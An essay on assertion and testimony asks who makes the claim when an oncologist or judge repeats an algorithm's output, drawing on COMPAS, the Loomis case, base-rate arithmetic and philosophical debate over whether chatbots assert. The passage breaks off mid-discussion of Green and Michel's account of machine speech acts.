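# Who makes the claim when a clinician or judge repeats an algorithm's output

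## Assertion, testimony and prediction software

Prediction software estimates something unknown about a person, such as whether a growth is cancerous or whether an offender will commit another crime, by comparing that person's data with records of earlier cases. Hospitals and courts mostly use it as decision support, which means the software displays an output and a clinician or judge formally makes the decision. The clinician or judge usually also speaks to the person concerned, and often repeats what the software displayed. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about who is then making the claim. The debate draws on older work about assertion, the speech act that presents something as true and commits the speaker to it.

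An oncologist might tell a patient "the lesion is malignant" mainly because an image classifier (a program that sorts scans into categories) flagged his scan. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) uses nearly the same words, spoken by a doctor, as its example of an assertion with heavy consequences. Similarly, a judge might call a defendant "high risk" because a risk-assessment tool placed him in its top band.

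The judge in the example is modeled on the trial judge quoted in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The tool was COMPAS, made by Northpointe. The trial judge told Eric Loomis that the COMPAS assessment had identified him as someone "at high risk to the community". Then, in ruling out probation, he said that Loomis's history and the risk tools "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". COMPAS has no band for extremely high risk, so the judge added "extremely" himself. He later said that the scores only corroborated his findings and that he would have passed the same sentence without them. The judge in the example therefore relies on the tool more than the real judge said he did.

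### From past cases to an output

To build an image classifier, developers collect scans that doctors have already diagnosed, often by biopsy. They run a procedure that gradually adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the number the program computes from each scan agrees with the known diagnosis as often as possible. Then they freeze the weights. When a hospital feeds in a new scan, the program computes a number from it and displays a flag if the number exceeds a threshold that the developers or the hospital chose.

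COMPAS uses simpler arithmetic. Its maker's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), compares it to car insurance, where insurers record which kinds of driver have accidents and charge a new driver according to the kind he resembles. Staff enter information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The software calculates a raw score for general recidivism, meaning a return to crime, as a weighted sum of 25 items. It then ranks that score against those of a norm group, a reference population of offenders, and shows the tenth into which it falls, from 1 to 10. Scores of 8 to 10 are labelled "high". The agency using the software can choose the norm group, so the same answers might be rated "medium" with one group and "high" with another. Because the score compares a defendant with a group, what anyone can say about him individually on the basis of it is a separate question.

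Both programs are fixed predictors, whose developers decided in advance every output they can display. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead composes sentences that nobody wrote in advance. Developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text, and then fine-tune it, for instance with human ratings of its answers. If a user types "are you sure?", it produces more text, which may contain a reason for the first statement or withdraw it. Williams and Bayne count this behaviour, which thermometers, clocks and recorded messages lack, as one reason to take seriously the idea that chatbots assert things, although they doubt that current chatbots are asserters in the full sense. One product can also combine both kinds of program. A hospital could have a language model write a paragraph around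 a classifier's number, and the oncologist would then receive her sentence already written.

### What an assertion does

To assert is to claim that something is the case. Since Gottlob Frege and Charles Sanders Peirce, philosophers have distinguished the act of claiming from the content claimed, because the same words can occur without anyone claiming anything. An oncologist who says "if the lesion is malignant, we will operate" has not said that it is malignant. Words can even present something as true, in a thin sense, without being an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* compares this to an obsolete label on a bottle, which still reads "vinegar" although nobody now applies it to the contents. The dispute about the classifier's flag is over whether anyone is asserting what it indicates about this patient, and if so, who.

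*The definition of assertion* (Marsili, 2024) holds that a speaker asserts a proposition when she explicitly presents it as true and thereby takes on two responsibilities. She is accountable, meaning that other people may criticise her if the proposition turns out to be false. She also has what Marsili calls discursive responsibility, a duty to respond when someone fairly asks "Is that true?" or "Do you really know that?" She can give reasons, refer the questioner to someone whose word she relied on, or take the claim back. In this section, "answerability" means discursive responsibility, so the person answerable for a claim is whoever others can rightly ask for reasons and for a correction.

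If the oncologist had said "I'd guess it's malignant", the patient could sensibly ask why she thought so, but "do you really know that?" would be out of place, because the oncologist never suggested that she knew. If she says "the lesion is malignant", the question is fair and she has to answer it.

In Robert Brandom's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, the speaker also authorises the hearer to claim whatever follows from what she said. Sanford Goldberg argues that the hearer may pass challenges back to her. So the patient can tell his employer that he has cancer and, if the employer doubts it, point to the oncologist. She could point in turn to a pathologist who had examined the tissue, but it is much less clear whether she can point to the classifier. John MacFarlane's formulation lets a speaker defer to another *asserter*, and if neither the classifier nor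 anyone behind it has asserted anything, she has no one to defer to. She would then have to give her own reasons, which might be reasons for trusting the classifier, or withdraw the claim.

A speaker relays an output by passing it on to someone else, whether or not they vouch for it, and endorses it by asserting its content in their own name. A clinician who says "the program flagged your scan" relays the output without endorsing it, while one who says "the lesion is malignant" endorses it. The Wisconsin judge's first sentence is worded as a relay, but he was explaining to a man why he would not get probation, so a listener could reasonably hear it as an endorsement. Even a speaker who only relays an output asserts that the software displayed it, and is responsible for that claim.

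Philosophers disagree about what underlies these practices. Timothy Williamson and his followers explain assertion by the norm that one must assert something only if one knows it. Rival versions replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. A speaker who breaks the norm still makes an assertion, because the norm still applies to her. Peirce, and later Brandom, explain assertion mainly by the speaker's commitment. Others look to the speaker's attitudes and intentions. Frege took an assertion to be the outward sign of a judgement. On an analysis in the spirit of Paul Grice, the speaker must intend the hearer to believe her, and to do so partly because he recognises that intention.

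Marsili's definition is one of the commitment theories, and choosing it affects whether a program can count as asserting anything. If asserting means taking on responsibilities, a program is less likely to qualify, because nobody can shame it or call it to account. It might qualify more easily under theories that define assertion by its function of producing true beliefs in hearers, which Williams and Bayne also discuss. Still, the commitment definition usefully describes what the patient and the defendant can do with the statement once they have heard it.

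### Testimony and instruments

Testimony is a person's assertion, offered to others as a reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the central difficulty as specifying how people manage to learn from what a speaker says. The philosopher Philip Nickel sets out one proposal, the assurance view, in a handbook chapter. It holds that when people tell us things they give us their assurance, and that we can gain knowledge because of it. Some of its defenders add that the hearer may acquire a right of complaint against the speaker if the claim proves false. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports this argument and critics' replies to it.

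People rely on a thermometer because its reading varies with the temperature. If it misleads them, they may blame the manufacturer, or themselves for not checking it, but they have no right of complaint against the thermometer. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, borrow Brandom's example of a parrot that squawks "that is red" whenever something red comes into view. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as he could from a photocell. But the parrot has not told him so, because it does not understand that a red thing is coloured and cannot also be green all over, and it cannot defend the remark. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like those squawks. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, say that a standard view in epistemology restricts testimony to humans. They also present an intermediate notion,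 quasi-testimony, under which a device can assert or testify in some conditions even though it differs from a person.

The comparison with a thermometer is imperfect because a thermometer shows a number of degrees, while a risk tool shows the word "high", which somebody chose as the label for a range of scores. A listener readily takes such a word as they would if a person had said it.

American evidence law has trouble with the same boundary. In *Machine Testimony*, the legal scholar Andrea Roth explains that when a litigant offers a human assertion for its truth, the law subjects it to safeguards such as impeachment, which means attacking the credibility of the source, and the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. Courts have improvised with existing categories to handle the outputs of machines, from thermometers to expert systems. The safeguards do not transfer easily to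 these outputs. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* (2023), Roth counts machine output among the kinds of information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose.

### Causing a belief, answering for a claim, deciding, paying

Suppose the patient sees the flag on the monitor before the oncologist has spoken, and concludes that he has cancer. The software has caused his belief, though nobody has told him anything. If the oncologist then tells him and he refuses to believe it, she has still asserted it. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, separated what a speaker does in speaking from the effect on the audience for this sort of reason. Influence also doesn't require a claim. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability rules in healthcare, considers software that filters out clear negatives before a practitioner looks at the remaining images,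 and observes that the practitioner then becomes less likely to check the filtering.

Answering for a claim also differs from moral responsibility for the decision that follows it. A radiologist who tells a surgeon that a lesion is malignant answers for that claim, while the surgeon answers for operating. The judge makes both a claim and a decision within a few sentences, so the two are easy to confuse. When he calls the defendant "high risk", he makes a claim about what the defendant will probably do. His decision to refuse probation also depends on the purposes of punishment, only some of which concern reoffending, so he could be right about the risk and still choose the wrong sentence.

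Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to accept a penalty, and it can fall on someone who made neither the claim nor the decision, as when a hospital pays for an employee's mistake. It can also be shared. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about prescriptions issued by an AI agent, clinicians divided liability for a bad outcome among five parties. They generally assigned more to organisations than to individuals, except where the agent had escalated the case to a human, and they assigned the least to the patient, even with documented consent. Dividing liability this way may settle who pays but not who must explain. Sparrow and Flenady draw a similar distinction between people harmed by machines, who may seek compensation, and people wronged by machines, who may want to know who is to blame.

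### Four candidates

Who, then, has claimed that the lesion is malignant, or that the defendant is a high risk?

The software might be making the claim. The oncologist would then be passing on the classifier's finding roughly as she would a colleague's, and a patient who wanted reasons should ask the program. He can't question a flag on a screen, though he could at least type his question to a language model. One would need to check how reliable the program has been as an informant. Blaming the program would be odd, however, since Sparrow and Flenady report a near consensus against treating machines as moral agents.

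The maker of the software, or the institution that installed it, may have spoken through it. That would be a proxy assertion, which one party (the principal) makes through another (the proxy), as a company does through a spokesperson. Williams and Bayne retell Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. Although she does the talking, he is responsible for what she says.

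The principal is harder to identify with COMPAS. Northpointe designed the tool, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections selected it for statewide use in 2012, and the agency chooses the norm group, which helps determine what counts as "high". Northpointe makes some claims in its own name, such as that COMPAS has good predictive validity, but that claim is about the instrument, not Loomis. A defendant who took the maker or the agency to be the speaker would direct his questions and any blame to them, and would check the past cases, weights, cut-off points and comparison population.

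If the professional has made the claim, the software is an instrument, like a thermometer. The patient questions the oncologist, and blames her if she spoke without adequate grounds. To judge her grounds, he needs to know whether she studied the scan herself, whether she ordered a biopsy and what she knew about the classifier's errors. Some professionals can give few grounds for their claims. At a hearing after Loomis's sentencing, the defence's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared the defendant with a population from Wisconsin, New York or California. A judge in that position who calls a man high risk cannot say which population the man is being compared with.

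It may be that nobody makes the claim. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap, in which words look like testimony but have no responsible speaker. They model the term on the responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should answer for a harm or wrong but nobody can fairly be made to. Suppose an oncologist repeats a classifier's flag to a patient. The oncologist says she only relayed it, the company that makes the classifier described its product but never mentioned this patient, and the classifier cannot reply. The patient could still find out how often such flags have proved correct, as a listener could with a parrot's words. But if the biopsy came back clean, it would be nobody's place to retract the claim.

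## From a score to a claim about a person

An oncologist or judge who repeats an algorithm's output may be making any of several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

| What the speaker claims | To the patient | To the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| What the software displayed | "The program flagged your scan." | "You scored 8, which the software labels high." |
| How often people with that output have the outcome | "About a third of the patients it flags here have cancer." | "So many in a hundred offenders with an 8 commit a new offence within two years." |
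| How likely the outcome is for this person | "You probably have cancer." | "You will probably reoffend." |
| What is true of this person | "The lesion is malignant." | "You are dangerous." |
| What to do | "We should operate." | "I am not giving you probation." |

Each of these sentences can depend on choices by several parties, most of whom have never heard of the person it describes. The developers chose which outcome their program would estimate and which word it would display. They or the hospital set the threshold for a flag, and in the COMPAS case the agency picked the norm group. Whoever calculates a rate decides which people to count and how long to follow them. The speaker then applies the rate to one person, chooses her words and, if the decision is hers, acts.

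### The flag and the diagnosis

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the scans that show cancer (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Suppose also that 5% of the patients the hospital scans have cancer (the prevalence). Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have cancer, and the classifier flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who do not have cancer. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is therefore 45/140, or about 32%.

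An oncologist with nothing else to go on can correctly say "the program flagged your scan" but not "you probably have cancer", because only about a third of flagged patients have cancer. It's easy to slip from the first statement to the second because the program is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, and its maker could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate.

The predictive value depends on how common cancer is among the people scanned. If a specialist clinic used the same program on patients of whom 30% had cancer, about 79% of its flags would be correct, and "you probably have cancer" would be true of a typical flagged patient. With this sensitivity and specificity, the sentence is true when more than 10% of the people scanned have cancer. The monitor would show the same flag in both places. A hospital that starts scanning lower-risk people can therefore make its oncologists' sentence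 false without changing the software.

The flag is still useful because it raises the patient's chance of cancer from 5% to 32%. That is ample reason for a biopsy, and the oncologist can recommend one without believing that he has cancer. So a recommendation can be sound even when the diagnosis it seems to rest on would be false. Whether figures like these could ever justify her in saying outright that the lesion is malignant is a separate dispute.

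### What a rank of 8 means

The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* explains that a defendant's score out of 10 is a rank within the norm group, not a probability of reoffending, though a judge might take an 8 for an 80% chance. An 8 means that the defendant's raw score is higher than about 70% of the norm group's and lower than about 20% of them. In the composite group of 7,381 offenders, a score of 8 covers raw scores from just above 0.2 up to 0.4, on a scale that runs from about −2.8 to 1.9.

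The rank alone does not give a rate of reoffending. If nearly everyone in the norm group went on to reoffend, a tenth of them would still have a rank of 1. Northpointe similarly warns that a low rank on its violence scale would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence if the norm group happened to consist of highly violent offenders. The meaning of a rank therefore depends heavily on the agency's choice of norm group, which it may reconsider later. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft about the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, records that the department's assessments had until then used the composite group. The draft's stated purpose is to choose the best group for the future.

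Turning a rank into a rate requires following people with that rank and counting how many are rearrested. Lansing (2012) did this in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* for a version of the tool that Northpointe had customised for New York. She checked 16,303 cases of people who began probation supervision outside New York City in 2009 for any new felony or misdemeanour arrest in the next two years. Police rearrested 34.0% of the whole sample. The rate was 9.1% for people ranked 1, 42.6% for those ranked 8, 52.6% for those ranked 9 and 64.1% for those ranked 10.

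On these numbers, a New York probationer with an 8 was labeled "high risk" but would probably not be rearrested. The rearrest rate for his score was less than nine percentage points above the average. Telling a probationer with a 10 "you will probably be rearrested" would have been true, although he had the same label. The label is a convention. On Northpointe's substance-abuse scale, a rank of 5 counts as "highly probable".

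Lansing's figures are limited because people can offend without being arrested, and police can arrest people who have done nothing. The two years also included any time a person spent in jail. Still, she found that the predicted and actual rates matched closely across the ten ranks, so the scale did what it was built to do. If a judge took the 8 for a probability, the error would be the judge's, and the 42.6% would not show that the tool had failed.

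A judge who calls someone "dangerous" goes even further beyond the score. Northpointe built the general recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, which includes many offences that few people would call dangerous. COMPAS has a separate scale for violence, but a low rank on it doesn't mean that a person isn't dangerous in the ordinary sense. Northpointe describes a hypothetical man of 51 with two arrests for assault, others for domestic violence and a weapons offence, and the highest possible rank for history of violence. Because he is older and was 33 at his first arrest, his rank for future violence is only 3. If he were 25 and had been 16 at his first arrest, it would be 8. A judge who called the 51-year-old dangerous might be describing his past accurately but misreporting the software's prediction.

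The New York version also covers the last kind of claim in the table. It combines the recidivism and violence ranks in a grid that recommends a level of supervision, from minimum to high. Northpointe tells agencies to expect staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and encourages staff to override it when they do. Lansing found that staff overrode the recommendation in only 1% of the cases she studied.

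### From the group to the person

Northpointe's guide describes the risk scales as able to identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual". That limit is hard to reconcile with the product's use, which is to score one named person at a time. An insurer can accept such a limit because it charges thousands of drivers and only needs to be right on average, but a judge is deciding one person's sentence.

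Taken literally, the disclaimer would also rule out much of medicine, since a surgeon who tells a patient his chance of surviving an operation is relying on what happened to other patients. The rate for people like the defendant does seem to be some reason for an estimate about him, but someone has to decide which people are like him. Lansing found that police rearrested 40.9% of the probationers convicted under New York's penal law and 15.9% of those convicted under its traffic law, and the scale's equation does not account for this difference. The scale substantially overestimated the risk for certain traffic cases and for people from their mid-forties onward, and somewhat underestimated it for those aged 16 to 18. A man of 50 with a score of 8 and a conviction for drunk driving belongs to several groups with different rates, so anyone who tells him his chances has chosen which group's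 rate to use.

Courts have long been wary of this kind of inference. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, partly explains why with the example of a concertgoer who bought a ticket although 99% of the audience did not. If a court convicts him because of that percentage, he is punished for what strangers did, and his own decision to buy a ticket makes no difference. She also compares two cases in which a ride-sharing car injures a pedestrian. In one, a witness who is right 80% of the time says the car was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The probability is the same, yet the testimony seems a more legitimate basis for holding Uber liable. One explanation she gives is that if courts relied on the percentage, Uber would always pay, and rival firms would have little reason to drive safely.

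Her examples concern things someone has already done, for which individual evidence might exist. Nobody can witness a future offence, and a judge who estimates risk without software also generalises from other offenders. The examples therefore don't show that the estimate is illegitimate, but they help explain why a defendant might resent even an accurate one. "You are dangerous" sounds like a conclusion about his own character and intentions, but it rests largely on what other people did. Geddes's wider complaint is that a defendant's own reasons to stop offending come to matter less than the features he shares with past reoffenders.

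Applying the output to a person requires another assumption, which *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) illustrates with an invented program called SmartCredit. The program rates a mortgage applicant, Lucie, as high risk. It has processed a very large collection of data, C, and its result might be better put as "something satisfying C is high risk". This becomes "Lucie is high risk" only if someone assumes that C describes Lucie. Because C is so large, some of the data will often be wrong.

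The same can happen in a courthouse. If a clerk enters another man's arrests, the score may be correct for that data but no guide to the defendant. A judge who then says "you are a high risk" has vouched for the clerk's data entry as well as the statistics. Cappelen and Dever also consider a rival view, on which the data work like a mental file that is about whoever the information came from, however inaccurate it is. On that view, the output was about Lucie from the start and is false of her, but someone still has to check the data.

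### What the label stands for

A speaker can get the arithmetic right and apply the result to the right person, yet still not know what the displayed word refers to. Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen (2021), in *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma*, call this a "semantic black box", to distinguish it from the more familiar complaint that nobody can follow a program's calculations. Their example is acute kidney injury. Hospitals use software that alerts staff when a patient meets the criteria for it.

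The standard definition of acute kidney injury, known as KDIGO, relies on urine output and on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Telling whether creatinine has risen requires a baseline, which could be a measurement from before the patient came to hospital, the lowest value from earlier in the stay, the last value before intensive care, the first value in intensive care, or an estimate by back-calculation. Staff can also measure urine hourly or as a twelve-hour total. Pierce and her co-authors cite a review that found 44 different interpretations of the definition in publications on automated detection, and they maintain that all 44 comply with it. They add that 95% of the studies used creatinine alone because urine output is harder to obtain from electronic records, even though it is more informative about the patient's prognosis.

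The same patient could therefore have acute kidney injury according to one hospital's software and not according to another's. Pierce and colleagues imagine an alert that might lead staff to change the do-not-resuscitate status of a patient who had refused dialysis. They consider this fair if the alert means that she will soon need dialysis, and outrageous if it means only that her urine output has dropped for a while. A doctor who tells the family "she has acute kidney injury" would be repeating the alert accurately in either case.

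They acknowledge that the ambiguity is older than the software. On their account, automation matters because a nephrologist who applies the criteria herself can check which measurements went into them, while the recipient of an alert usually can't, and because a single program repeats its interpretation across thousands of patients. They doubt that a sharper definition would help, since the existing studies used other ones, and they rely instead on human expertise. Having the alert list the measurements behind it and the ones it lacked seems a more modest remedy, and they ask for something close to this themselves. They mostly discuss detecting an injury that has already occurred, but a program that predicts one would also depend on whichever definition its developers used to sort the training cases.

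That last point is close to Cappelen and Dever's answer to the more general question of what makes an output mean anything. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names. A speaker can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, because his parents gave him that name and other people passed it on. Her reference depends on this history, not on what is in her head. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training plays the same role for a program as naming does for a person. SmartCredit's output means "high risk" because its developers trained it on past cases that someone had marked as high or low risk.

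They describe the proposal as schematic, and its details are hard to work out. Suppose the programmer marks three reliable borrowers as high risk by mistake. The output might then mean "high risk", or it might mean "high risk or one of those three". If she adds invented borrowers to the data, it might mean only "someone she would consider high risk".

Even the formula that scores the program's errors during training could affect what its output means. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the program's probability and the actual result, counted as 1 or 0. The log-loss score uses the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the actual result. If the program gives a truly high-risk borrower a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2% and the log-loss penalty by 50%. Training with log-loss therefore produces a program that avoids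 confident mistakes and may track a slightly different property. Cappelen and Dever would choose the candidate meaning that gives the program's users the most knowledge, with the odd result that the same program's output could mean different things in two banks.

The theory can be useful even to someone who doesn't accept all of it. If developers trained a classifier on biopsy results, "malignant" on the screen plausibly refers to what a pathologist would find in the tissue. If they trained it on radiologists' opinions of the scans, it may refer only to what a radiologist would say. The meaning can also change while the word stays the same. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that retrains its program to reduce the money lost on bad loans instead of the number of bad loans. Its "yes" used to mean that a loan was safe from default, and now means that it is safe from *costly* default. They also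 imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself after its initial training. It might become better at finding cancer than the people who trained it, settle on a medically sounder category, or drift towards some meaningless feature of the blood.

When the oncologist says "malignant", she means what doctors mean by the word, even if the program's output has come to track something else. In that case, she changes the claim by repeating it, and neither she nor the patient would notice.

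### Quoting, reporting, endorsing and finding

Speakers can repeat an output with different degrees of commitment to it. A judge who quotes it ("the screen reads 'high'") has to get the word right. A judge who reports it with attribution ("according to the software, you will probably reoffend") has to get the meaning right, and this report is wrong if the software gave a rank of 8 and no such probability. Attribution means he doesn't have to defend the software's result, but he is still responsible for stating it accurately. The judge in the Loomis case misstated the result if he meant "extremely high risk" as a report of what the tools found. A judge who says "you will probably reoffend" without attribution endorses the claim, and the software is at most his reason for it.

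In speech these forms are hard to tell apart, since nobody can hear quotation marks. The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay *Footing* (1979) draws finer distinctions between the *animator*, who voices the words, the *author*, who composes them, and the *principal*, whose position they state. (This use of "principal" is wider than the one for proxies, because Goffman counts a person who speaks for herself as her own principal.) In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. A press secretary who reads out a minister's statement, written by an aide, is only the animator.

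When the judge says "high risk", he is the animator and Northpointe composed the phrase. He is also the principal of the claim about the defendant if he is endorsing it, but not if he is only quoting, and he may say the same words in either case. Goffman's scheme shows what the dispute is about but doesn't settle it, because one can often establish who voiced a sentence and who wrote it and still not know whose position it states. The same difficulty arises when the oncologist reads out a paragraph that a language model composed, along with the question of whether a program can be an author.

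A judge can also change a defendant's legal position by calling him a high risk. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin used the term "verdictives" for speech acts that deliver a finding on the basis of evidence or reasons, such as acquitting, estimating, grading and diagnosing. Some verdictives have official force. When an umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out, even if the umpire saw it wrongly. Similarly, a court's finding that a defendant is a high risk takes effect in his case until another court sets it aside, even if it is mistaken. The oncologist's diagnosis is also a verdictive, but it doesn't change the lesion.

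Austin put sentencing in a separate class, the exercitives, in which a speaker decides that something is to be so rather than judging that it is so. COMPAS's rating of "high" has neither kind of force on its own. It has legal effect only if someone with the authority to adopt it does so, and that person cannot pass sentence just by quoting it. A judge who refuses probation because of the score has accepted at least that the risk is high enough to matter, even if he carefully attributed the score to the software.

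## Whether the software or its maker makes the claim

The words "according to" don't show whether software can make a claim. A judge who says "according to the software, this man is a high risk" seems to attribute a claim to the software, as he would to a person if he said "according to the probation officer", but people also say "according to the thermometer". Even if software can't make claims, the company that built it or the agency that installed it may have made one through it.

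Philosophers who write about this mostly have chatbots in mind. Only some of their arguments apply to fixed predictors such as COMPAS and the image classifier.

### Reasons to think that chatbots assert things

One of Williams and Bayne's three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously is that chatbots have the function of informing people. A model trained only to predict the next token may have no function beyond producing likely text, but fine-tuning can give it the function of producing true sentences. People keep using chatbots partly because enough of those sentences are true. This function is relevant to assertion because, on many theories, assertions aim at truth.

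This reason applies at least as strongly to a risk score. Northpointe built COMPAS to predict reoffending, and agencies would have little use for it if its ranks were unrelated to what offenders later did. But serving to inform people can't be enough to make something a source of assertions, because thermometers do that too and hardly anyone thinks they make assertions.

The other two reasons concern things that thermometers don't do. The second is that chatbots appear to switch between kinds of speech act, such as asking, recommending, warning, pretending and quoting. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinated" mean that it presented a falsehood as a fact, and they wouldn't make the same complaint about a short story it had written on request. The third, already mentioned, is that chatbots can answer a challenge with a reason or a retraction. COMPAS can't display "high" as a guess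 or a joke, and its display stays the same if a defendant protests that he is nothing like a typical reoffender. So only the first reason supports the view that COMPAS makes claims, and it supports the same view of a thermometer.

### Understanding, belief and other minds

Williams and Bayne consider four objections to these reasons. The first is that a speaker has to understand what she asserts, and a program that has processed only text may have learned how words go together without understanding what they are about. They reply that understanding comes in degrees, and that much of it consists in knowing what follows from what. For example, a person blind from birth can partly understand "red". Many chatbots now also process images and sound.

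The image classifier has the opposite shortcoming. It works directly on scans and may be better than any chatbot at identifying malignant lesions, but nothing in it connects malignancy with spreading, surgery or death. If partial understanding consists in drawing inferences, a language model has far more of it than the classifier.

Another objection is that assertion requires attitudes such as belief and intention. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone asserts nothing, and neither do ants that happen to trace those words in the sand. People can assert what they don't believe, so the requirement may be only that the speaker is capable of believing or disbelieving the statement. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not match one's belief.

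Language models might have something like beliefs. In an experiment that Williams and Bayne cite, Marks and Tegmark found patterns in the internal activity of two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Other researchers urge caution about such results. There is much less to look for in COMPAS, because its arithmetic has no step that could select a different output to display.

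Another objection is that assertion, on Grice's analysis, seems to require an ability to think about other minds. The studies Williams and Bayne cite found this ability unreliable in the models of 2023 and 2024, though newer models may do better. Their reply doesn't depend on that improvement. Children under three arguably lack the ability too, and adults often communicate with cruder methods, so perhaps a lesser form of assertion requires only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs. A chatbot can explain a tumour differently to a surgeon and to a frightened patient, whereas COMPAS displays the same score of 8 to every reader.

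The last objection is that assertion is a practice with norms, and only entities subject to those norms can take part in it.

### The thermometer with a feedback button

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop this objection in the most detail in *AI assertion*. They hold that an entity can make assertions only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that they serve to describe how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A language model without fine-tuning fails the first requirement. Models fine-tuned to give correct answers may meet it, but they fail the second.

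According to Williams and Bayne's summary, Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for being open to sanction:

- Other people keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can track a chatbot's errors, and fine-tuning on human ratings makes its later outputs depend on people's judgements of the earlier ones. Some chatbots may therefore meet the first two conditions. But something can be bad for a chatbot only if the chatbot has interests, and Butlin and Viebahn think it would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, to have any. They see little reason to believe that chatbots do.

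To show why the third condition is necessary, they imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Users track its credibility and it responds to them, yet it seems implausible that the thermometer makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

A classifier could easily work like this thermometer. If the hospital reported every flag that a biopsy contradicted, and the developers retrained the program each month on those reports, the classifier would meet the first two conditions about as well as a chatbot does. COMPAS meets only the first because its weights are fixed. Lansing's study of New York probationers tested COMPAS's credibility, but only people could act on her results. Northpointe, however, has a great deal to lose if its product gets a bad reputation.

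The third condition matters because sanctions do more than make speakers more accurate. If that were their only purpose, a program that improves whenever people report its errors would seem to lack nothing important. But a patient who complains to an oncologist about a false diagnosis wants more than to make her more accurate. He thinks she owed him more care and wants her to feel that she failed him, which makes sense only if failing him can leave her worse off.

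### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne accept that these objections have weight but think most of them show only that chatbots have the features of assertion to a limited degree. They compare chatbots to toddlers. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "zoo!", it's unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and a reputation for unreliability would do her no real harm. But she can learn from corrections such as "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". Williams and Bayne call this kind of speech *proto-assertion*, which has only some of the features of assertion or has them in a partial form.

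Williams and Bayne place advanced chatbots in the same category as toddlers, though with a different mix of features. For example, chatbots follow the norms of assertion far more closely than toddlers do, but Williams and Bayne don't claim that chatbots are nearer to full assertion overall. They exclude the thermometer with the button, whose inclusion would make the category trivial, because it can't defend its readings, switch between kinds of speech act or form anything like a belief. If someone added these abilities, they say, it would no longer be so obvious that the thermometer fell outside the category. By that standard, COMPAS and the classifier aren't proto-asserters either, because they have an informative function and a track record but few of the other relevant features.

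Proto-assertion does less to settle who answers for a claim. Suppose a toddler says "zoo!" and her father tells his wife "she went to the zoo today", but the girl actually went to the park. His wife would correct him, and he could not defend himself by saying that their daughter had claimed it, because he knew how far he could trust her. An oncologist who repeats a chatbot's sentence would be in a similar position. Even if the chatbot had proto-asserted it, she could not defer to the chatbot as she could to a pathologist.

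Cappelen and Dever, whose example SmartCredit is a fixed predictor, are more willing to say that software makes claims. They suspect that existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on human beings, and predict that a more abstract theory would fit machine-learning systems. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever have not produced such a theory or shown that it would be better. At the other extreme, the philosopher Mallory treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children use as a fire engine. If he is right, a chatbot doesn't tell a patient anything when the patient reads its diagnosis. On his view, chatbots and calculators also don't differ in any deep way, which Williams and Bayne find hard to accept.

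### Machines that could assert outright

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, doubt that anything can be partly a speech act. They call asserting, promising and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". They think a machine could perform a complete speech act under certain conditions, but they first discuss something simpler that many machines already do.

A system engages in "verbal signalling" when it produces a sentence and its designers built it to convey the information in its sentences. Similarly, a tree frog's bright skin signals that it is toxic. A harmless mutant with the same skin gives a false signal, but it hasn't lied. COMPAS's "high" seems to be a verbal signal too, although it is a single word rather than a sentence.

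A speech act requires more than signalling. Philosophers usually require intentions, but Green and Michel substitute *objectives*, which they think a system could have without being conscious. In their view, a machine would believe that the marble is in the bowl if it had a representation in the form of that statement, treated the representation as matching the world, could tell marbles from dice, and could infer that the marble is not in the cup. The conditions for an objective are similar, except that the machine treats the representation as something to bring about.

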